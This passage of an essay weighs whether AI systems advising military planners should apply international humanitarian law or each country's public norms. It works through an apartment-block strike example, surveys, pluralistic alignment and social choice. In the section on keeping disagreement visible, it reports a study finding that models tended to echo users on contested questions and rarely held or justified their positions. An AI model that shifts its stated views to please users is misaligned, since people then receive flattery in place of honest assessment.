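The first argument for a shared legal minimum is that governments have consented to it. Every state has ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and 174 have joined Additional Protocol I. A company that builds these rules into a model holds the planner's country to promises its government has mostly made already. Governments made those promises without knowing whether their own people would be carrying out air strikes or living under them, which makes the rules fairer than ones written during a war. A government's consent doesn't prove that its people agree, and some of those governments were dictatorships. But most people seem to share the basic principle, since 83% of respondents in the 2016 Red Cross survey wanted combatants to avoid civilians.

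A legal minimum also protects people who have no vote in the attacker's country. If a system followed public opinion there, it would give the residents of the block only as much weight as that public does, and the experiments on force protection suggest that this would not be very much. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), written from experience in the Global South, warns that people who can neither build automated weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer most from their use. These people also have the least influence over the companies that train the models.

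Outsiders can check whether a model applies the legal minimum, because the treaties are public and anyone can compare the model's answers with the text. They could describe the same strike twice, swapping the two countries' names. Under IHL the answers should match, whereas the Indians and Americans in Schwartz's experiments were more forgiving when a friendly country dropped the bomb. However, outsiders can test only the models they can use, and they would need the army's agreement to test a classified system.

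Finally, the law doesn't change with wartime anger. Article 51 of the Protocol stays the same the morning after the enemy shells a town, when the planner's neighbours may feel differently about the enemy's civilians. The drawback is that the law is also slow to adapt when weapons change.

### What people want on reflection

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue more generally against training AI on aggregated preferences, because majorities often hold values that damage their own societies. In a survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. An assistant that followed local opinion there would help people arrange informal payments, and so help preserve the corruption that made the payments necessary.

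Kazeev and Phan want developers to make competence the goal of every model, pursued within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model could adapt to local customs and reasonable disagreements about values only within those limits. If no answer satisfied all the limits, the model would refuse.

Much of their argument rests on a gap between what people say they value and what they reward. People say they want honest AI, for example, but give better ratings to answers that agree with them. Similarly, most Americans in the Iran experiments endorsed the principle of sparing civilians, but many of them chose against it when soldiers' lives were at stake. An AI that applied a legal minimum would follow the principle rather than those choices. If a short reminder about the law is enough to turn many people against the bombing, they probably weren't very attached to it, which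 weakens the objection that choices under pressure show what people really want.

Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean the rule of law in general, with predictable rules that bind both citizens and the state. They don't discuss the laws of war, so applying their argument to air strikes extends it.

They also report that earlier work, including a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, grounded such limits in human rights or public deliberation. In war, what human rights require depends largely on IHL. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues in wartime, but that the laws of war determine which killings violate it. But human rights add a moral reason for the legal minimum, because the residents hold these rights themselves, whatever their government has signed or done.

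### Which rules have states accepted?

A developer who decides on a legal minimum still has to choose which rules to include. The table sorts the rules by how widely states accept them.

| Level of acceptance | Rules | What they cover in the apartment block case |
|---|---|---|
| Every state has ratified them | The 1949 Geneva Conventions | Treatment of staff and residents whom the attackers capture in a raid |
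| Some military powers never joined the treaty, but much of it is also customary law | Distinction, proportionality and precautions in Additional Protocol I | Whether the post is a lawful target, and the duties to weigh the harm and look for alternatives |
| States or experts disagree about how to apply them | The meaning of "excessive" and "feasible", and which indirect effects count | Whether ten deaths are too many, and whether a raid that would cost three soldiers is feasible |

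The Geneva Conventions deal mainly with people in enemy hands, such as prisoners of war and civilians under occupation, and contain little about bombing. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Ordering the power to protect and destroy civilian lives*, the regime negotiated in 1949 neither stigmatised nor criminalised area bombing or starvation blockades. If the attackers chose the raid, the Conventions would govern how they treated anyone they captured. But if a developer included only these treaties, the AI could tell the planner almost nothing about the air strike.

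The Protocol contains the rules on air strikes, and as customary law they largely bind even the powers that never joined it. But some customary rules depend on the type of war. Maritano reports that 13 of the ICRC's 161 customary rules apply only in wars between states and two only in civil wars. Another eight apply in wars between states but only "arguably" in civil wars, and three differ in content between the two. A system that used this list would sometimes have to find out what kind of war the planner was fighting.

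The ICRC's list is probably the best starting point for a legal minimum, because it is public and includes the rules on bombing. But it is a humanitarian organisation's study, and no state voted on it. Where states dispute a rule, the AI should say so. On reprisals, for instance, it should mention that Britain and the United States reserve a narrow exception for their governments.

### The same answer for three people

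Under this legal minimum, an AI would tell the planner, the resident and the reader abroad that the attacker may target a working command post but must weigh the harm to the people upstairs and look for a safer way to achieve the same aim. It would give all three the same answer regardless of yesterday's shelling.

The legal minimum would not settle for any of them whether the ten deaths were acceptable. It rules out extremes, such as destroying the whole block to kill one sniper, but the scholars and officers whom Statman and colleagues questioned disagreed about how much civilian harm is acceptable in less extreme cases.

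Kazeev and Phan want an AI to present the range of reasonable views when no outside benchmark makes one side correct and both answers respect the fixed limits. The number of acceptable deaths seems to meet this test, since nobody has found a benchmark for it. Their own examples are milder, such as economic growth against conservation, and the people who choose in those cases usually bear some of the consequences. A planner who hears that reasonable people accept anything from 2 to 60 deaths can pick the most convenient number. The legal minimum therefore leaves the hardest part of the decision to the person ordering the strike, unless the developer adds a stricter standard.

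Kazeev and Phan also propose that developers publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that researchers, regulators and affected communities can challenge it. They want audits to check whether localised answers stay above the floor. Some models behaved differently in English, Japanese and Portuguese in Touchent's nuclear game, so these audits would have to cover every language in which the system operates.

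### Powerful states wrote much of the law

*The adoption of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (Burra, 2026) traces a colonial bias in the law, which a legal minimum would inherit. In the nineteenth century, European states developed the law of occupation to protect each other's sovereignty after a military defeat. Jurists held that colonised peoples had no sovereignty, so the law did not protect them, even though it was worded neutrally and presented as universal.

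The Geneva Conventions only partly fixed this. Bugnion, in *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, counts 59 states at the conference that adopted them. Nearly half were African, Asian or Latin American, according to Burra, but the treaties took little account of colonial wars. A draft of Article 3, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, had expressly covered "colonial conflicts". Some Western states objected, and the final text does not mention such conflicts. India and other newly independent states still read the article as covering them.

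States outside the West also helped shape the laws of war. *The Great Humanitarian* (2019), based on Western and Soviet archives, finds that the Soviet delegation worked surprisingly closely with the ICRC and was essential in supporting plans to restrain colonial warfare and inhumane treatment. The delegation also weakened some of these protections by opposing stronger enforcement. In 1977, newly independent states got Additional Protocol I to recognise wars against colonial domination as international conflicts. Burra describes this as correcting a historical wrong.

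This history gives developers a reason to include more than the 1949 treaties. A developer who tried to be neutral by using only the texts that every state has ratified would keep the version that former colonies had least influence over and leave out the rules on bombing. India and Pakistan have also stayed outside the Protocol, so the split isn't simply between rich and poor countries.

Kazeev and Phan answer a similar objection, that their limits are a product of Western culture. They accept that any defence of the limits comes from within some tradition, but argue that each limit has an external test. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. This argument works well for accuracy but less well for the laws of war, because officials could have applied the colonial exclusions with perfect consistency. The better defence of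 these laws is that the states they once excluded have since joined the treaties, helped to rewrite them and invoked them for their own protection.

### Lawful acts can be wrong

The drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not ban area bombing, so an attack can be lawful and still be an atrocity. The same worry comes up in debates about autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the General Assembly's disarmament committee heard that even if an algorithm can determine what is legal, it can never determine what is ethical.

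A floor doesn't require a system to claim otherwise. It could tell the resident that the strike may be lawful, that this depends on facts the attacker has not published, and that many people would still consider it wrong. Such an answer has to distinguish "lawful" from "legitimate". Kazeev and Phan also say that their lawfulness limit doesn't oblige a model to carry out every lawful request, and that developers can keep safeguards against lawful but harmful ones. The objection defeats the claim that legality is all that matters, but supporters of the floor don't need to make that claim.

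### The floor as a ceiling

A more practical danger is that armies will treat the legal minimum as the whole standard. The Pentagon did this when it demanded "all lawful uses" in its AI contracts, which left suppliers no room to set their own limits. Armies often hold themselves to stricter limits than the law sets, for example by referring any strike expected to kill a civilian to a higher commander. But if software marks a strike as "lawful", a tired planner may stop looking for a way to kill fewer people.

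Developers can reduce this risk by letting instructions make the legal minimum stricter but never weaker. An army could tell the system to accept only attacks expected to kill no civilians, but the system would reject an instruction to ignore the residents. The system could also start with the duty to take precautions, showing the planner alternatives such as the raid, a smaller bomb or a different hour before giving any opinion on legality.

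Nobody seems to have tested whether legal advice from an AI makes people more or less restrained. Carpenter and Montgomery's experiment suggests that legal reminders restrain people, but it described a flagrantly illegal attack. Most real decisions are more like a strike whose legality is arguable, and telling people that such a strike is lawful could make them less restrained.

### When the facts are wrong

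A system can contain every rule and still approve an attack on a school because it misidentifies the building as a barracks. ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that combatants must make context-specific judgements when they carry out an attack. A model working from last month's images may lack that context. In the apartment block, the staff might have left overnight, or 30 relatives might have moved in with the ten people in the estimate.

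This problem affects every standard. A system that followed national opinion or the residents' wishes would be just as wrong about an empty command post. The law at least has rules for when the facts are uncertain, such as the duty to verify a target and the presumption that a home is civilian. A developer can apply these rules by having the system list the facts its answer depends on, with their age and source, and not call a strike lawful until a person has confirmed those facts.

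The legal duties stay with people in any case. ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) proposes limits on the design and use of decision-support systems to preserve human judgement in legal decisions about force. On this view, a legal minimum built into the software should be used to check a planner's decision, never to certify it as lawful. Psychologists' findings on automation bias make it doubtful that a planner with a few minutes to decide will use it that way.

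### The Martens clause and the public conscience

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a compromise that is now part of the laws of war and known as the Martens clause. Under the clause, people in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

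The 1899 text referred to the usages of "civilized nations", and the Geneva Conventions kept similar wording. The 1977 Protocol replaced this wording with "established custom", a small correction of the kind Burra describes.

Lawyers disagree about how much legal effect the clause has. On the most modest reading, it is only a reminder to states that custom still applies where treaties have gaps. Others use it to interpret unclear rules, and the most ambitious treat humanity and public conscience as independent sources of law. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But in the same opinion the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake, so the clause evidently doesn't settle hard cases by itself.

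Opinion surveys may be evidence of public conscience, but they are not evidence of customary law. Customary law requires state practice, meaning what governments and armies actually do, and *opinio juris*, the conviction that the law requires them to do it. As Maritano describes, the ICRC's researchers looked for both in military manuals and legislation from around the world, and in their own archives on nearly forty conflicts. Nobody proposed polling the public. The researchers did have to decide whether statements as well as actions count as practice, and whether the practice of states specially affected by a rule should carry more weight. Scholars still argue about these choices.

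In a 2016 survey, 59% of Chinese respondents said that one side's violations free the other side to break the rules. But China has joined the Protocol, and those views don't change its army's legal duties.

It would still be odd to interpret "public conscience" without considering what the public thinks. But a survey answer may be a passing opinion, and a dictate of conscience should not change with the wording of a question. Americans' support for bombing an Iranian city fell sharply when researchers mentioned the law first or offered a peace deal, and no one can say which answer reflected their conscience. A finding that holds across countries and questionnaires is better evidence. The view that combatants should avoid civilians comes closest to this, since a majority held it in 15 of the 16 countries surveyed in 2016, but treaties already cover that principle.

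The clause can add protection where treaties leave a gap, but it cannot take protection away, so a poll in which most people favoured bombing a city could not make the bombing legal.

In the *Kupreškić* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal relied heavily on the clause to find that customary law bans reprisals against civilians, a ban Britain disputes. It argued that a customary rule can emerge under the pressure of humanity and public conscience even where state practice is scant or inconsistent. A survey would hardly have helped the judges, since the 48% of respondents who denied in 2016 that one side's violations free the other from the rules were a plurality, far short of a dictate of public conscience.

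A developer could reasonably treat consistent survey results as a reason for extra caution where the law has a gap, but it would be a mistake to tell users that those results are the law.

### Geneva, November 2026

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are the clearest current example of such a gap. ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* confirms that IHL applies to them, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Most governments say they want one. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states supporting another in 2026.

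The forum for agreeing on binding rules was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference met in Geneva that November to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

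Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service JURIST. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Russia also blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates spent the whole week in informal talks.

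In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) tracked the wording as it weakened. He supports a treaty and openly criticizes both countries.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" suggested in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol" |
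| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The delegates accepted the last version. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The experts now have a deadline, but either power can still veto their text.

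The result shows a weakness in the argument from consent. Consent gives a legal minimum its authority, but it also lets the states with the most advanced weapons keep that minimum low. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed the next one, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The majority cannot turn its view into customary law by declaring it so. Its votes may express a legal conviction, but custom also requires state practice, including that of specially affected states, which are arguably the ones that build these weapons.

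A company can still require its models to refuse to select and attack people without human control, as Anthropic did for lethal autonomous warfare. It would have to present the rule as its own policy, supported by most governments, and not as part of the legal minimum, which contains only what states have accepted.

States that want a treaty could also leave the CCW. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that they are increasingly prepared to do so if the talks stay blocked. The model would be the Oslo Process, in which a group of governments negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, completing it in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW will produce, but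 the armies most likely to use the weapons would not have agreed to it. A developer would then have the same difficulty as with Additional Protocol I.

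## Should AI follow the norms of each country?

A legal minimum does not settle whether ten deaths in the apartment block are too many. Under localisation, the AI would answer by the norms of the planner's own country. This is sensible for many questions on which cultures differ, but the people killed by the use of force often live outside the country whose norms the AI follows.

### From disagreement to a norm

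The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes three claims that advocates of localisation tend to conflate when they go from "populations disagree" to "each should get its own norm". Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that their disagreements are much more significant than their agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to a group, such as a society. The third claim is about conduct, and is usually that we should tolerate people whose morality differs from ours.

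Surveys can test only descriptive relativism, the claim that moral views differ between societies, and surveys about war partly support it. Respondents across the countries in the 2016 Red Cross survey mostly agreed that combatants should avoid civilians, but views on attacks in populated places differed greatly between countries.

Even a perfect survey would record only what people believe. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies to AI David Hume's point that facts alone never establish what anyone ought to do. People may choose an answer out of deep conviction, because they are following the crowd, or because they misunderstood the options, and the survey records the same choice in each case. Similarly, Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that strong public support for a discriminatory policy would not make the policy just.

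Metaethical relativism doesn't imply that developers should adapt AI to each country's norms either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers deny that relativism implies tolerance. If moral rules hold only within a society, then so does the rule "tolerate other societies", and a society that rejects this rule does nothing wrong by its own standards.

Relativists also disagree about whose standards count. Agent relativists judge an act by the standards of the person who does it, so the planner's country would set the norm for the strike on the apartment block. Appraiser relativists, who are more common, judge an act by the standards of whoever is making the judgement. An AI built on their view could tell the planner the strike is acceptable and the resident that it is wrong, and both answers would be correct under appraiser relativism.

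The philosopher Gilbert Harman, a relativist, argues that some moral judgements apply only among people who have implicitly agreed on what to do. Two countries at war share few such agreements, and the clearest ones are probably the treaties that both have joined. A developer who took this view seriously might therefore settle on something like the legal minimum.

### Why people disagree

Moral realists believe that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, so they have to explain why people disagree so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists their usual explanations, which include mistakes about facts, self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little reflection. Realists find it hardest to explain "radical" disagreement, which would persist even without these shortcomings. Even John Mackie, who argued that there are no moral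 facts, accepted that the diversity of moral codes does not directly imply this. Scientists disagree too, and few people conclude from this that there are no scientific facts.

Much of the disagreement about force may not reflect different basic values. The 2016 question about attacks in populated places was vague, so people in different countries may have pictured different attacks. Wong (1998) notes in *Descriptive relativism* that societies can also apply the same values under different conditions. Conscription, for example, may explain part of the gap between Israelis and Britons over protecting soldiers. Relativists reply that such explanations don't cover every case. One of Wong's examples is whether it is right to sacrifice an innocent person for the sake of a hundred others, which is close to the planner's question.

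Attitudes to retaliation may be another case of radical disagreement. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed higher rates of some kinds of violence among white people in the American South to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to minor insults. They traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violent retaliation deterred cattle thieves. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively argue that this difference between North and South might remain even if people were fully informed and thought carefully. If they are right, some disagreement about retaliation is very deep, but it is within one country, and a single American norm would hide it.

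Adapting AI to each country's norms raises a problem whether moral realists or relativists are right. A national majority can be mistaken about which deaths are acceptable if the realists are right, and if the relativists are, the developer still has to choose between the attacker's standards and those of the people who live where the attack happens.

### Favouring one's own side

Some apparent differences in norms may come from people favouring their own country. In the ICRC's 2016 survey, 23% of respondents said health workers should treat only the wounded and sick civilians from their own side. Schwartz's experiments on nuclear strikes found a similar bias towards friendly countries.

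Many people think they owe more to their compatriots than to strangers, so what realists would call self-interest may be a sincere moral view. One way to check is to ask whether someone who wants their own army to put its soldiers first would allow the enemy's army to do the same. If so, they hold a norm that both countries could follow, rather than just taking a side.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a stricter check, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Neuman points out that the result depends on how people handle risk. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that people have an equal chance of being anyone and want the best average result. Suppose a person could be any of the three soldiers or ten residents, both plans would destroy the command post, and the estimates are right. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, that person would choose the raid, because the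 chance of dying would be 3 in 13, compared with 10 in 13 in the air strike. Critics of Rawls object that real people have loyalties, and that we can learn little about how they should live from a choice made without them. But a planner's loyalty to the three soldiers gives the residents no reason to accept the strike.

### The case for local norms

Where the law leaves a question open, an elected government seems to have a better claim to decide it than a software company. If the company decided, its values could spread to every country that buys its product. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence of such a default, citing studies in which many models' views skewed male, white,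 American, liberal and wealthy. If many armies relied on one model, they would also share its mistakes.

Humility is another reason for AI to follow each country's norms. Most Europeans of the colonial era believed their values were superior, and their laws of war reflected that belief. In 1947, while the United Nations debated human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. Few people would go that far today, but a developer can reasonably doubt that its staff know how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Neuman warns that a model whose answers always refer to rights and harm reduction may be repeating the professional norms of educational and technological institutions. Calling those answers unbiased would make one culture's morality the standard for all others.

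In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for self-government. They include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies whose power is in question. They want users and communities to decide what an AI should aim for, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one. They contrast "consented guidance", which people have authorised, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets people's goals. They also reject the idea that a system should satisfy every preference, including inappropriate ones.

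Kazeev and Phan reply that a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm. They add that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever people the developer paid to rate its answers. The second point is damaging because a company that estimates a country's norms from a poll or a group of raters hasn't let that country govern itself. A law passed by parliament or a published military manual has a much better claim to represent a country's norms, since citizens can read, challenge and change it.

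### Three ways to build in pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is research on AI systems that represent or adapt to many people's differing values instead of one average. Sorensen and colleagues define three versions:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable.
- A steerable model answers faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value.
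- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

The 2016 figures on attacks in populated places show how these approaches differ. Among Americans, 36% called such attacks "wrong" and 50% called them "part of war", compared with 75% and 24% of Chinese respondents. The table shows the answers someone would get if they asked whether it is wrong to attack fighters in a town, knowing that many civilians will die.

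| Version | A user in the United States | A user in China |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Many people think it is wrong, while others see it as part of war", with reasons for each view | The same answer |
| Steered to the country's most common answer | "It is part of war" | "It is wrong" |
| Distributional, per 100 users | 36 read "wrong", 50 read "part of war" and 14 get no opinion | 75 read "wrong", 24 read "part of war" and 1 gets no opinion |

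The Overton version depends on which views count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could require a minimum level of public support. A 20% minimum would include both views in both countries, but a 25% minimum would exclude "part of war" from the Chinese answer, because it had only 24% support there. Presenting the views as equals would also mislead a Chinese reader, since opinion in China is split three to one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that models at the time struggled to do this.

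Steering gives the clearest answer but hides the most disagreement. If the model answered "part of war", an American user would read that as the national view, even though half of the Americans surveyed did not say it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can stereotype the people they are meant to represent. A developer doesn't have to steer by nationality, though. A user could ask for a pacifist's or a military lawyer's answer and would know which perspective the model was using.

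The distributional version reproduces the survey almost perfectly, but it would be absurd as advice. If the model drew each answer independently, an American planner who asked twice would get two different answers about 60% of the time (1 − 0.36² − 0.50² − 0.14²), and a Chinese planner about 38% of the time. Whether the residents lived could depend on the draw. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They recommend the method for other tasks, such as simulating a population or testing a questionnaire before a survey. Even for those tasks, a developer may have to correct the model, because Sorensen and colleagues found early evidence that standard alignment training makes a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in a population.

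### Victims abroad

In most examples from the debate about local values, the people whose values are followed also bear the consequences. Kazeev and Phan want career advice to reflect whether a user's culture is individualist, and advice on old age to reflect how much families there rely on each other. Bad advice of this kind harms the user or the user's family. But an air strike across a border harms people who had no part in forming the attacker's norms.

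Suppose the United States and China were at war, and each used a system steered to the most common answer its public gave in 2016. The American system would treat an attack on fighters in a Chinese town as part of war, while the Chinese system would treat the same kind of attack in an American town as wrong. Chinese civilians would therefore have less protection than American civilians because the Chinese public was stricter. It is hard to think of a principle that would justify this.

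Systems that learned from opinions about particular attacks could be worse, because people tend to favour their own side. One country's system would approve its army's attacks and condemn the enemy's, and the enemy's system would do the reverse. Each army could then cite an apparently neutral system in support of its attacks. An Indian system trained on the answers in Schwartz's experiment, where a strike by India had more support than one by Pakistan, would favour India in this way.

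A defender of localisation could point out that voters often make decisions that hurt foreigners, for example on tariffs or pollution, but states have accepted limits on killing foreign civilians that they haven't accepted on tariffs. The usual arguments for self-government also apply only to the people who govern themselves. According to public reason, an influential view in political philosophy, a government may coerce people only on principles that all its citizens could reasonably accept. The residents of the apartment block are not citizens of the country that would bomb them, so its voters' agreement doesn't justify the strike to them.

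LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, says the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost". He counts the people a system affects among its principals, the parties whose interests it should serve. In predictive policing, he notes, the communities most affected have the least ability to correct the model. Residents under a foreign army's air strikes have even less, since they can't vote for the foreign government, sue the supplier or probably even learn which system the planner used.

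*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It develops training methods that aim to maximize total benefit while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and tests them on people's preferences about problems such as kidney allocation. A developer could use such a limit to protect foreign civilians, but only after deciding to count them as a group, and a developer who builds a system on one country's opinion might never do so.

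The argument from victims abroad counts against local norms that permit more civilian deaths, because those norms put the risk on people who had no say. It does not rule out stricter norms. If a country's voters want their army to accept fewer civilian deaths than the law allows, the extra risk is mainly to their own soldiers and their own chance of winning, and a self-governing people can choose to take those risks.

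### Who speaks for a country?

A national norm also overrules people in the country who disagree with it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists neglect of diversity within cultures as a standard objection to relativism. Across the 2016 sample, women and younger people were significantly more likely to call attacks in populated places wrong, while men, older people and those with high incomes were more likely to call them part of war. A system that followed the most common American answer would favor one of these groups over the other and present its view as the whole country's.

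National opinion also changes, sometimes during a war. Gazans' support for Hamas's decision to attack Israel in October 2023 fell from 71% to 37% within 14 months, so a system that followed the majority would have reversed its answer. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) treats such shifts as a basic problem for any model meant to match a population's views, along with the difficulty of choosing which population to match and the inequalities that shape what people say.

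A developer who froze the norm at an earlier date would be following people who had not yet seen the war. Spizzirri argues that a fixed set of values becomes unreliable once it no longer adapts to the circumstances it is applied to. But a developer who updated the norm every month would follow wartime anger. Laws and military manuals are a reasonable compromise, because governments can change them but usually take some time to do so.

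The system would also have to identify each user's country, and language is not a reliable way to do so. English is widely used in both Nigeria and the United States, but the shares of people who called attacks in populated places wrong differed by 45 percentage points. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, so a system that relied on language might apply Russia's norms to someone sheltering from Russian shelling in Kharkiv. Location is not much more reliable for refugees or soldiers serving abroad.

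Kazeev and Phan suggest a more modest use for such clues. If someone asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country, the model can use the language of the question to guess which law applies or, better, ask. Military questions need similar context, because a state's treaty obligations depend partly on whether it has joined Additional Protocol I. The system should therefore find out which army the planner serves. This is a question of legal fact, so the system can answer it without adopting the country's opinions. Models already behave differently across languages without anyone intending it, so developers would need to check that only the intended parts of an answer changed.

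### Adding up preferences

Localisation would still require a developer to combine many people's values into one answer. People within each country disagree, so the developer would have to do this separately for each of about 200 countries instead of once for the whole world.

Social choice theory studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In its most famous result, published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that the collective ranking places one option above another whenever everyone prefers it, that the collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person dictates the result.

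The Borda rule, a common method, gives options points according to their place in each person's ranking. An invented example shows how it breaks the condition about two options. Suppose 60 people prefer the raid to the air strike and 40 prefer the air strike. The raid wins by 60 points to 40. Then somebody adds a larger bomb to the list.

| | Ranking | Raid | Air strike | Larger bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
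| 60 people | Raid, air strike, larger bomb | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 people | Air strike, larger bomb, raid | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total points | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

First place now earns two points and second place earns one. The air strike wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it is better than the raid. The larger bomb was nobody's first choice, but adding it changed the result because 40 people ranked it above the raid, which put the raid in third place for them.

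Companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites research showing that RLHF implicitly uses a voting rule, the Borda rule, when the raters differ in ways that the data don't record. A company could therefore build this rule into its model without choosing it.

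Arrow's theorem does not prove that collective choice is hopeless, though it is sometimes read that way. It doesn't apply to a choice between two options, so a simple majority can decide between "wrong" and "part of war". It also assumes that people only rank the options and don't say how strongly they feel. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) accepts that societies can make progress despite lasting disagreement about values. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that formal conditions like Arrow's reveal the assumptions inside each method, so developers can compare them openly. A company that says its model follows "American norms" should be able to name the voting rule it used.

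### Keeping disagreement visible

Several proposals from 2026 would have an AI show people the disagreement instead of averaging their views. Neuman explains that a single moderate answer may sound wise while hiding several groups whose values are incompatible. In the apartment block case, an answer such as "force should be proportionate and civilians deserve care" would offend nobody, but it would do nothing to resolve the disagreement between the planner and the resident.

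A model can also hide disagreement by agreeing with whoever is talking. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model which adapts to each user may look pluralistic across all its conversations, while each user meets only their own opinion. They propose three habits for a model to follow within a conversation:

- Scoping means saying that a view is one of several reasonable ones.
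- Signalling means pointing out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence.
- Repair means changing position only for a good reason, such as new evidence, and never because the user insists.

If the planner said that the strike was obviously justified, the model would reply that many people disagree and explain why. It would hold its position if the planner got annoyed and repeated the claim, but if the planner revealed that the command post was directing an assault that night, it would revise its view and explain what changed it. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small test of two models that are now outdated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and found that both tended to follow the user on contested questions and scored poorly on repair. The researchers acknowledge that somebody still has to decide which reasons are good.

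*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that goes further and argues against the user. It summarises the user's values, builds a profile with opposing ones and defends that profile in conversation. It also tries to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values, which would help in the apartment block case. Evidence could settle a disagreement between the planner and the resident about whether destroying the post would stop the shelling, but not one about whether a soldier's life should count for more than a civilian's.

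Some users would welcome this approach. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively pushes a position, often because they wanted to make their own decisions or distrusted whoever had built the system. However, a reader abroad has time to consider both sides, while a planner may have only minutes and must still decide whether to order the strike.

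### Describing a norm and acting on it

An AI can report what a country's people believe without applying those beliefs. It can accurately tell the planner how Americans divided over attacks in populated places in 2016, along with the limits of the survey. It could report Chinese or Palestinian opinion in the same way without contradicting itself or endorsing any of these views.

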